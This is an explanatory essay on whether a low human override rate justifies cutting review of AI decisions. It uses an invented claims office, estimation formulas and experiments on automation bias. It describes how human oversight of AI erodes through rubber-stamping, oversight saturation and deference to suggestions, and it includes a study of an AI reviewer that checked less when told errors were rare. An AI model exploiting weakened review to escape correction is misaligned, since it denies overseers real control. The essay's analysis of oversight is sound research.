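# High agreement between human reviewers and AI as a reason to cut human review

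## The argument from agreement to less review

Many organisations, including welfare agencies, banks, hospitals and software teams, now let an AI draft decisions and have a person check each draft before it takes effect. This is usually called human review, or keeping a "human in the loop". Checking takes time and money, so organisations eventually ask how much of it they need. The easiest figure to get is how often reviewers object. If they rarely do, it is natural to conclude that most of the checking could stop.

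Take an invented claims office that receives 10,000 insurance claims a month. An AI reads each claim and proposes to pay it or refuse it. A member of staff sees the proposal next to the file and either approves it or changes it. Last month the staff changed 100 proposals, which is 1%. The manager now wants them to check only one claim in ten, picked at random, and to let the other nine go out as the AI drafted them. The reasoning runs like this:

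1. The staff could object to any proposal.
2. They rarely do.
3. So the AI is rarely wrong.
4. So the office can cut review.

Rare objections are evidence that the AI is rarely wrong only if the staff would have noticed its bad proposals. If asked how the office knows that they would, the manager would probably answer that they look at everything and find almost nothing wrong. That answer relies on the same 1% figure, so the manager is using it as evidence both for the AI and for the people whose job is to test the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, instead treats a lack of overrides as an indicator of failed review. It says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

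Staff may also be less free to object than the manager supposes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives two cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims, many employees working under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy passed automated debt notices without proper review. If a manager forbids overrides, advisers will agree with the algorithm every time, so their agreement isn't evidence that the algorithm is any good.

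Suppose an inspector with perfect knowledge reviewed the claims office's work for the month and found that 500 of the AI's proposals were wrong. The staff had corrected 80 of these, but had also changed 20 proposals that were correct. The table gives the terms for these quantities.

| Term | Meaning | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of reviewed AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
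| Agreement rate | The rest of the reviewed outputs | 99% |
| Review coverage | Share of AI outputs that a person checks | 100% now, 10% under the manager's plan |
| Error rate (e) | Share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them | 500 of 10,000, or 5% |
| Detection rate (d) | Share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides | 80 of 500, or 16% |
| False override rate (f) | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides | 20 of 9,500, or about 0.2% |
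| Released error | A wrong output that passes review and takes effect | 420 claims |

The manager can see the override rate, the agreement rate and the coverage, but none of the rows below them. The override rate combines e, d and f into a single number, so an office whose AI made 100 mistakes and whose staff caught every one would report the same 1%.

### Two conclusions from one figure

People use a low override rate to support two different conclusions, that the AI is reliable and that this review adds little, often without noticing when they switch between them. In the invented office, only the second is true. The AI is not reliable, since it gets one claim in twenty wrong, but reviewers correct only 80 claims and make 20 correct ones wrong, so 60 more claims end up right than without review. At five minutes a check, this takes staff about 833 hours, or 14 hours for each additional correct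 claim.

So a manager looking at the 1% figure would be right to call the review nearly worthless, but badly wrong to call the AI nearly always right. A worthless review is as good a reason to repair the review as to drop it. If the same staff caught 400 of the 500 mistakes, few people would want to end the review.

Measuring the AI's reliability requires counting its errors without relying on reviewers' approvals. The usual method is a sampled audit, a second check of a random share of cases to estimate how many are wrong. The audit is more useful with blind review, in which the auditor judges each case without seeing the AI's answer. To check an AI judge's classifications of transcripts in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), researchers gave a human annotator 30 transcripts and the marking rubric but withheld the AI's verdicts.

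Any count of errors also needs a reference standard, meaning the judgement or outcome that the auditor treats as correct. That standard can be wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, scored a model against labels that people had assigned, and warned that the labels were judgements and might be mistaken. In one disagreement between the annotator and the AI judge in the transcript study, the researchers concluded that the annotator had misread the rubric.

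None of that shows whether the review adds anything. To find out, the office needs the detection rate and the false override rate. It can measure the detection rate with planted errors, which are known wrong outputs put into the review queue. Airport security does this when it projects fictional threats onto X-ray images of real luggage. The result describes only the reviewers, who could have a high or low detection rate however many real errors the queue contains. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also lists error detection rate and override frequency as separate indicators.

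### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, traces the term to Mosier and Skitka. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In the claims office, a clerk who signs a wrongful refusal recommended by the AI, or pays a fraudulent claim it did not flag, would count as agreeing with it. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,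 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). On one set of hard questions, participants who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

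Time pressure can produce the same approvals in a reviewer who does not trust the AI at all. Approving a claim takes one click, while finding the mistake in it may mean opening the policy, reading the medical report and ringing the garage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in reviewing AI-written code. Working out what a change should do and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking approve, so shallow review becomes rational even for a person who means to be careful, at least while the damage from a missed defect feels remote. It is less clear that time pressure makes people defer more to machines, because *Stuck on Suggestions* cites experiments in which time limits increased dependence on automation and others in which they reduced it. It is safer to claim only that a clerk with no time to open the file cannot find what is wrong in it.

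Less checking is not always a failure of either kind. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, and they accepted low-stakes outputs more readily. But some said they had started checking less closely without noticing at the time.

### How low override rates feed themselves

Automation bias and time pressure can distort the override rate more over time because managers use that rate to decide how many reviewers to keep. Say the claims office has ten reviewers with 1,000 claims each. Seeing few objections, the manager moves two reviewers to other work, leaving the other eight with 1,250 claims each and four minutes per claim instead of five. They miss some mistakes that they would have found with the extra minute, so the override rate falls from 1% to, say, 0.8%. The AI hasn't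 changed, but the lower rate makes it look better and seems to justify moving another reviewer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which repeated approval requests have worn down scrutiny until reviewers approve by reflex. Reviewers may then disengage and lose the skills the job needs, and all of this can go on long before any particular failure gets through. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe reviewers at AI developers as facing a choice between rubber-stamping the work and passing the review to more AI agents.

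The loop can continue without any change in workload, because reviewers who expect fewer errors check less. The EDPS observes that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff losing attention when models are right most of the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple mathematical model in which reviewers decide how long to check based on the error rate they believe in. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does will, if they still check at all, release ten times as many errors as one with the right belief. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, so the result is only suggestive about people. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5%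 of briefs, against none when it had the true rate. A manager who congratulates staff on 99% agreement is, in much the same way, telling them to expect few errors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired reviewers will end up rewarding outputs that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether disagreement declines over time, because a decline could mean that reviewers are increasingly going along with the AI.

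Whether the manager's plan to check one claim in ten reinforces the loop depends on how the saved hours are used. If all ten reviewers stay, they can spend fifty minutes on each remaining check instead of five, and they might well catch a larger share of the errors in the claims they check.

### The case for cutting review

The manager has real reasons for wanting less review. The invented office spends 833 hours a month on it, and claimants wait while their files are in the queue. Where an AI works quickly, the delay can matter more than the hours. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Reviewers can also make decisions worse. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the risk that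 reviewers may introduce errors that would not otherwise have existed. If the claims AI made only 10 mistakes a month, and the staff caught all of them but wrongly changed 20 correct proposals, the office would make better decisions without the review.

Cutting review could be worthwhile even if the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Checking one claim in ten with the current staff would save 750 hours a month and leave about 54 more claims wrong. The time saved would outweigh the harm if each wrong claim took less than 14 hours to sort out, with the harm to the claimant counted as part of those hours. The manager's conclusion would then be correct, but the argument for it would still be bad, because this calculation doesn't depend on the AI being rarely wrong.

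Lijo calculates when checking stops being worth the time it takes. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a mistake, a caught mistake takes 10 minutes to repair, and a released one loses the office 600 minutes. Catching a mistake then saves 590 minutes. If e is the share of drafts that contain a mistake, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about e/5, so it saves more time than it takes only if e is above 5/590, or roughly 0.85%. The threshold is higher for slower reviewers, so poor review is harder to justify. To use this threshold, the office has to estimate e from audited drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%, it would need 352 audited drafts in a row with no mistakes. Last month's 9,900 approvals don't count towards the 352, because nobody knows what the staff would have noticed.

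In some places the law affects the plan whatever the error rate. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* reports that, under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement must be part of every decision an organisation makes about a person, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. On that view, nine claims in ten would become fully automated decisions. The present arrangement may also be legally risky, because EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result. The ICO took a similar position in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it said monitoring reports should flag reviewers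 who routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

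## What an override rate can and cannot show

Every override either corrects a wrong output or changes a correct one. As a share of everything reviewed, corrections are the error rate times the detection rate, e × d. Mistaken changes are the share of correct outputs, 1 − e, times the false override rate, f. The override rate, r, is the sum:

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

In the claims office, 5% × 16% gives 0.8% and 95% × 0.21% gives 0.2%, which add up to the 1% on the manager's report.

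The manager knows the override rate, r, and wants the AI's error rate, e, but doesn't know d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, or f, the share of correct outputs that they change. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes the same problem in disease surveys, where the simplest model has three parameters and the data supply one piece of information. An override rate of 1% could come from an AI that is never wrong and reviewers who needlessly change one output in a hundred, from an AI that is always wrong and reviewers who catch one mistake in a hundred, or from an AI with any error rate in between.

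Less extreme cases are enough to cause trouble. Suppose the reviewers never change a correct output, so that f = 0. Here are three offices with 10,000 cases and an override rate of 1%:

| Error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong outputs | Caught | Released with review | Released without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 20% | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

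All three managers see 100 overrides and 9,900 approvals. Ending the review would release 100 more errors in each office, so when f = 0 the override rate measures what the present review catches. It also gives a minimum for the error rate, since the AI must have made at least the 100 mistakes that reviewers caught. But it doesn't give an upper limit, which a manager needs before letting the AI work unchecked.

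### When the override is the mistake

If reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of correct outputs and the override rate stays at 1%, some of the 100 overrides are mistakes, and the reviewers caught fewer errors than in the table above. The figures below are averages, so they include half cases.

| Error rate (e) | Mistaken overrides | Errors caught | Detection rate (d) | Fewer wrong outcomes thanks to review |
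|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 10.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 3% | 20 |

Between 40 and 50 of the 100 overrides did harm, and each of these offset the benefit of a good override. The net gain from review, as a share of all outputs, is therefore r − 2(1 − e)f. This formula assumes a choice between two answers, such as paying or refusing. If the reviewer has to supply an amount, they may replace one wrong figure with another, which makes the net gain smaller.

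In the top row, the override rate equals the error rate only because the number of errors reviewers missed happens to equal the number of correct outputs they changed. A manager who used one rate to estimate the other would be right by accident. Mistakes also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which used an AI judge to decide whether titles recommended by other models existed in a catalogue. The judge made 24 mistakes on 201 hand-checked items. It wrongly marked 16 titles as missing and 8 as present, so the share it placed in the catalogue was only 4 percentage points too low.

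As the AI improves, a larger share of the overrides will be mistakes. Lewis and Torgerson describe a herd of cattle in which about 1% have tuberculosis. A blood test detects 91% of infected animals and wrongly flags 3.5% of healthy ones, but an animal that tests positive has only a one in five chance of being infected, because there are so many more healthy animals. Likewise, suppose an AI errs once in a thousand cases, and reviewers catch half of its errors and wrongly change 0.5% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, they will fix 5 errors and introduce about 50. The manager would still see 55 overrides a month, and might well take them as proof that the reviewers were needed.

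### Two explanations for a falling rate

The same formula quantifies the loop in which low override rates lead to less careful review. In one hypothetical office, the AI is wrong 5% of the time throughout, reviewers never override a correct output, and their detection rate falls from 60% to 10% as their workload grows. The table compares this office with one where the detection rate stays the same and the AI improves.

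| Override rate | Reviewers get worse: detection rate | Released errors per 10,000 | AI gets better: error rate | Released errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 200 | 5% | 200 |
| 2% | 40% | 300 | 3.3% | 133 |
| 1% | 20% | 400 | 1.7% | 67 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 450 | 0.8% | 33 |

Released errors more than double in one office and fall by five-sixths in the other, but both managers see only the same override rates. Either manager could tell from the falling rate that something had changed, but not what it was.

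### Working back to the error rate

If the office measures d and f separately, it can solve for the error rate. Writing the formula as r = f + e(d − f) and rearranging gives:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

For the claims office this is (1% − 0.21%) / (16% − 0.21%), or 5%, the same figure that the inspector with perfect knowledge counted. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Here the reviewer takes the place of the medical test. The detection rate, d, is the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and 1 − f is its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An office can estimate d by giving reviewers outputs with planted errors, and f by giving them outputs already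 known to be correct.

Because the formula divides by d − f, the estimated error rate is very sensitive to small changes in d and f when reviewers catch few errors. With r = 1% and f = 0, a detection rate of 80% implies an error rate of 1.25%, and changing d by two percentage points makes little difference. A detection rate of 5% implies an error rate of 20%, but this becomes 14% if d is 7% and 33% if d is 3%. Small changes in f can matter as much. If d is 5%, the estimated error rate is 11% when f is 0.5%, 2.4% when f is 0.9%, and below zero when f is 1.1%. A negative result means that at least one of the inputs is wrong. If f equals d, reviewers override correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, so r is the same whatever the AI's error rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula then divides by zero.

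Edwards and colleagues also show how to calculate the estimate's uncertainty. If an office knows d and f exactly, the standard error of e is √(r(1 − r)/n) / (d − f), where n is the number of outputs reviewed. With 10,000 claims and an override rate of 1%, the standard error is half a percentage point if d is 20% and two points if d is 5%. In practice, the office has to estimate d, which usually adds more uncertainty. If reviewers caught 5 of 100 planted errors, the fuller formula, which accounts for this added uncertainty, would put the AI's error rate at 20%, with a 95% interval from about 2.5% to 37.5%.

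This also happens in real applications. In Edwards and colleagues' own example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is large mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Ravikumar tried the correction on a film catalogue with only three hand-checked titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

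Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applied this correction to AI judges marking other models' answers to exam questions. Where the judges could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, the intervals for that model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. The correction is therefore least useful to offices whose reviewers catch very few errors. A different estimator, PPI++, worked better. It gives less weight to the verdicts of worse judges and relies more on answers that people have labelled. For an office with weak reviewers, the equivalent is to ignore the override rate and count the errors in a sample of audited claims.

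Edwards and colleagues suggest that a manager who has no measurements of d and f try plausible values as a fallback. If the manager believes that d is between 10% and 50% and f is at most 0.2%, an override rate of 1% implies an error rate between 1.6% and 10%. That range is wide, but all of it is above 1%, so the manager would at least know not to report the override rate as the error rate.

More reviewers can also supply the missing information. Lewis and Torgerson describe designs for medical tests that would also work here. Suppose three people each review the same claims without seeing one another's verdicts. There are eight patterns of approval and override, and since the total number of claims is fixed, seven of the eight counts are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the AI's error rate, plus a detection rate and a false override rate for each reviewer. In principle, the office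 could estimate all seven without anyone knowing which claims were wrong. But the method treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent. If all three have seen the same persuasive explanation from the AI, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the calculation will count those errors as correct outputs.

### Agreement by chance

High agreement can arise by chance even when two people judge separately. Suppose two clerks each approve 95% of claims at random, without opening a file. On average, they both approve 90.25% of the claims and both reject 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

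Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two random clerks score about 0, and two people who agree on everything score 1.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For some papers, two scientists independently rated whether each criticism was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 criticisms written by human reviewers, but kappa was only 0.12. The raters judged most criticisms correct, so chance agreement was high, at about 83% as implied by the kappa. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, 0.12 counts as "slight" agreement on one common scale and "poor" on another.

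Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa drops when one answer is rare even though raters seldom disagree. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which makes a much smaller correction for chance when answers are lopsided and came out at 0.81. They call that almost perfect, using a scale designed for kappa, although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that the scale is inappropriate for AC1. The choice of statistic should depend on its purpose. The 84.7% figure fairly describes how often the two raters gave the same answer, but the low kappa is a better warning for a manager who relies on reviewers to find the rare bad output. The published figures imply that at least one scientist rejected roughly 98 of the 568 criticisms, and that both rejected only about 11.

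Kappa does not fix this weakness in the override rate, though, because it corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement by copying. A clerk who copied every proposal would score 1. If the claims AI proposes payment 95% of the time and the staff's final decisions match its proposals in 99% of cases, kappa is about 0.89. That counts as "almost perfect" agreement on the more generous scale, even though the staff in this office catch only 16% of the AI's mistakes.

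### Two biases from medical testing

Medical researchers have long had names for the biases that can make a test look better than it is, and two of these biases apply closely to the claims office.

Partial verification bias arises when researchers establish the truth mainly for people who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so there is little information about cancers among men below it.

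The claims office would have the same problem if a supervisor rechecked every override but no approvals. The supervisor would find that 80 of the 100 overrides were right. Among these claims, reviewers would have overridden all 80 wrong proposals and all 20 correct ones, so d and f would both appear to be 100%. Their real values are 16% and 0.2%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes errors in the same directions, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low.

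The supervisor could also recheck 100 approvals at random. With 420 errors among 9,900 approvals, this should find about four. Each checked approval represents 99, so four errors would imply 396 missed errors in total and a detection rate of 17%, which is close to the true rate. But the sample could easily contain two errors by chance, implying a rate of 29%, or seven, implying 10%. A small second check therefore helps less than it seems to, because the corrected estimate depends on so few missed errors.

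This bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. It was also the most frequent source of bias in the studies covered by *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, because laboratories generally examined only the thyroid lumps that surgeons had removed. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides, with reasons, and also to test error rates on samples against a tolerance set in advance. The log alone would not show which errors reviewers had missed.

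Incorporation bias arises when a test's result forms part of the standard used to judge the test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* found a direct case, in which the same sobriety test was both the test under study and the measure of impairment. More often, the result affects the standard through an expert's judgment. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that clinicians often use a test's result to reach the diagnosis that researchers then compare with the test. An office does much the same when it measures its AI's accuracy against final decisions made by staff who saw the AI's proposals. When staff approve a proposal, it becomes the final decision, so the office counts the AI as correct for matching its own proposal.

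Withholding the AI's answer removes this bias, but it can remove useful evidence too. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* needed an expert panel to decide which patients had disease in the small bowel. The paper raises the concern that showing the panel the scans under study would inflate the scans' accuracy and that hiding them might lead to wrong diagnoses. The panel could have formed an opinion without the scans and then seen them before making a final decision, but the paper describes this as impractical for a study of its size.

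It is also hard to tell afterwards how much seeing the AI's answer influenced reviewers. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the AI judge's verdict next to each item. A second round of labelling on 59 items, with the verdict hidden, matched the original labels 94.9% of the time. But the second form also listed some different catalogue entries, so Ravikumar could not separate the effects of the two changes and does not claim that the verdict had no influence.

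### What the rate leaves out

Even if an office has established that f is zero, so that its override rate is exactly the share of outputs that review corrects, the rate does not fully measure the value of review. It gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrongful refusal. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists rated just over half of the correct criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as significant, and about one in six as so minor that they would be better removed. A count of objections includes both kinds. If each catch saves 10 hours, the claims office needs about 83 catches a month to make up for its 833 hours of review. If one catch saved 1,000 hours, that catch alone would be enough, even though the override rate would be only 0.01%.

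The override rate also describes the AI that the office has now. If an update tripled the claims AI's error rate to 15% and reviewers still caught 16% of the mistakes, overrides would rise from 100 a month to about 258, and somebody would ask why. That warning is part of what the office pays reviewers for, although it is worth nothing in a month without an update. Reviewing one claim in ten would still make the change noticeable, with overrides rising from about 10 a month to 26.

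The warning fails if the new AI's mistakes are harder to spot. If the number of errors tripled but reviewers caught only 4% of them, the override rate would drop to 0.8%. Fiedler's exam results suggest that such shifts can be large. On biology questions, an AI judge rejected one model's wrong answers 38 percentage points more often than its right ones. For another model, the difference was 9 points. When Fiedler used a single set of measurements to correct both models' scores, the model that was actually 5 points more accurate came out 33 points behind. An office that has measured its reviewers on one version of an AI would need to measure them again on the next.

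Finally, review may prevent errors that never reach a reviewer. The EDPS says that having a second person check a decision strengthens accountability, and the team maintaining the claims AI plausibly tests its changes more carefully when colleagues will see every bad proposal. If the checks stopped, the error rate could rise, and the office would release more than the 100 additional errors in the first table. The error rate could also fall, if the team has been skimping on tests because it relies on reviewers to catch errors. Override rates collected while review is running can't show which would happen. To find out, the office would have to reduce review for some claims and compare their outcomes with the rest.

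## Experiments on reviewers who see the AI's answer

An office's records rarely show how its reviewers would have decided without the AI. Researchers can find out by giving the same cases to two groups and showing the AI's answers to only one. If the group that sees the answers agrees with the AI far more often, seeing them caused the difference. Researchers who know the correct answers can also measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch.

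### Agreement with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the circularity directly in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and collected over 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One saw them as plain text, one as text marked as coming from an AI, and one as highlighted options on the form.

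In the control group, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Among people who saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on the format. An office that showed its reviewers the suggestions would therefore have recorded an override rate of 13–19%, although independent reviewers would have rejected 60%. Seeing GPT-4's answers produced just over half of the agreement that the office would have recorded.

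| How many of the five had to choose the label | GPT-4's labels chosen without seeing them | GPT-4's labels chosen after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The five people unanimously chose GPT-4's label at least three times as often when they had seen it as when they had not, so an office that took unanimity as a sign of quality would have been badly misled.

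Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the labels that people had chosen. They used the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that people also chose, and recall is the share of people's labels that the AI also chose:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an AI attaches a label to 20 excerpts and people attach it to 10, with 8 excerpts in common, then precision is 40% and recall is 80%. F1 is 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match.

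Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, likewise scored 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the higher scores reflect the incorporation bias described earlier.

The inflation varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score for discussion of the post-pandemic future stayed at 0.81, since people already tended to choose that label where GPT-4 did. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. The control group found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while a group that saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

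A manager who checked timings and attention tests for signs of careless reviewing would have found little to worry about. Workers took 66–79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw the suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, and they felt more confident in their answers.

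These figures may not carry over directly to a claims office, because the reviewers were crowdworkers, both models are old, and the labels were matters of interpretation on which people often disagreed even without an AI. A better model would presumably suggest more labels that people would have chosen anyway, so its suggestions would inflate agreement less. The suggestions may also have improved some labels, since the control group's majority was not necessarily right. The experiment therefore shows how much agreement grew, but not how many mistakes people accepted. The 0.79 is still not good evidence that GPT-4 labels well, because part of it is GPT-4 agreeing with itself.

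### Experts and wrong suggestions

Trained reviewers do somewhat better than crowdworkers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on the same decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested the wrong label, the crowdworkers were wrong 76% of the time and the tutors 66%. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion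 was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

People may defer to any suggestion, whether or not it comes from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether the source matters in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told the rest that an AI had.

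The AI label mattered only when the proposed mark was too harsh. In that case, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points away from the deserved mark if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. With controls for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, with no detectable difference between the two.

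A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out. The teachers could see which answers were correct, but on average they reduced this error by only about half in the harsh case and a little over a third in the lenient one. Most of the remaining error occurred regardless of who was said to have given the mark. Some of it may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking, which the experiment could not rule out because no group marked the same work without a proposed score.

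It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of its effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. Still, the finding suggests that a single detection rate can hide differences in how often reviewers catch each kind of error. If claims staff behaved like these teachers, they would be slower to overturn an AI's wrongful refusal than a colleague's, but no slower to overturn its overpayments.

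### Which errors get through

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of error in more detail. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored each participant on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

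Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in their instructions. The same lack of knowledge could also make them reject a correct answer. To recognise that one figure was correct, participants had to understand two ways to account for purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

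These differences can make an improving AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI makes 100 digit errors and 100 definition errors a month, and its reviewers catch 82 of the digit errors and 31 of the definition errors. An update then removes all the digit errors. The AI now makes half as many errors, but the number reviewers catch has fallen by almost three-quarters, from 113 to 31. A manager who relied on the override rate would overestimate the improvement, and the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers are worst at finding.

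Beck and colleagues also varied how much work an objection took. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group objected less often. They missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. In this case, a lower override rate did not mean worse decisions.

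A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and it did not matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey beforehand, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Two offices using the same AI could therefore report different override rates because their reviewers had different attitudes to AI. It is hard to say how far the AI's figures misled participants, because all of them saw the figures and some of the tables would have been difficult anyway.

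### When the AI gets worse

One reason to keep reviewers is that they might notice when a reliable AI stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 physicians, over a third of whom were final-year medical students. They told the physicians that an AI for classifying heart sounds had been 96% accurate in validation tests. Each physician then classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI to be right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

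The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this.

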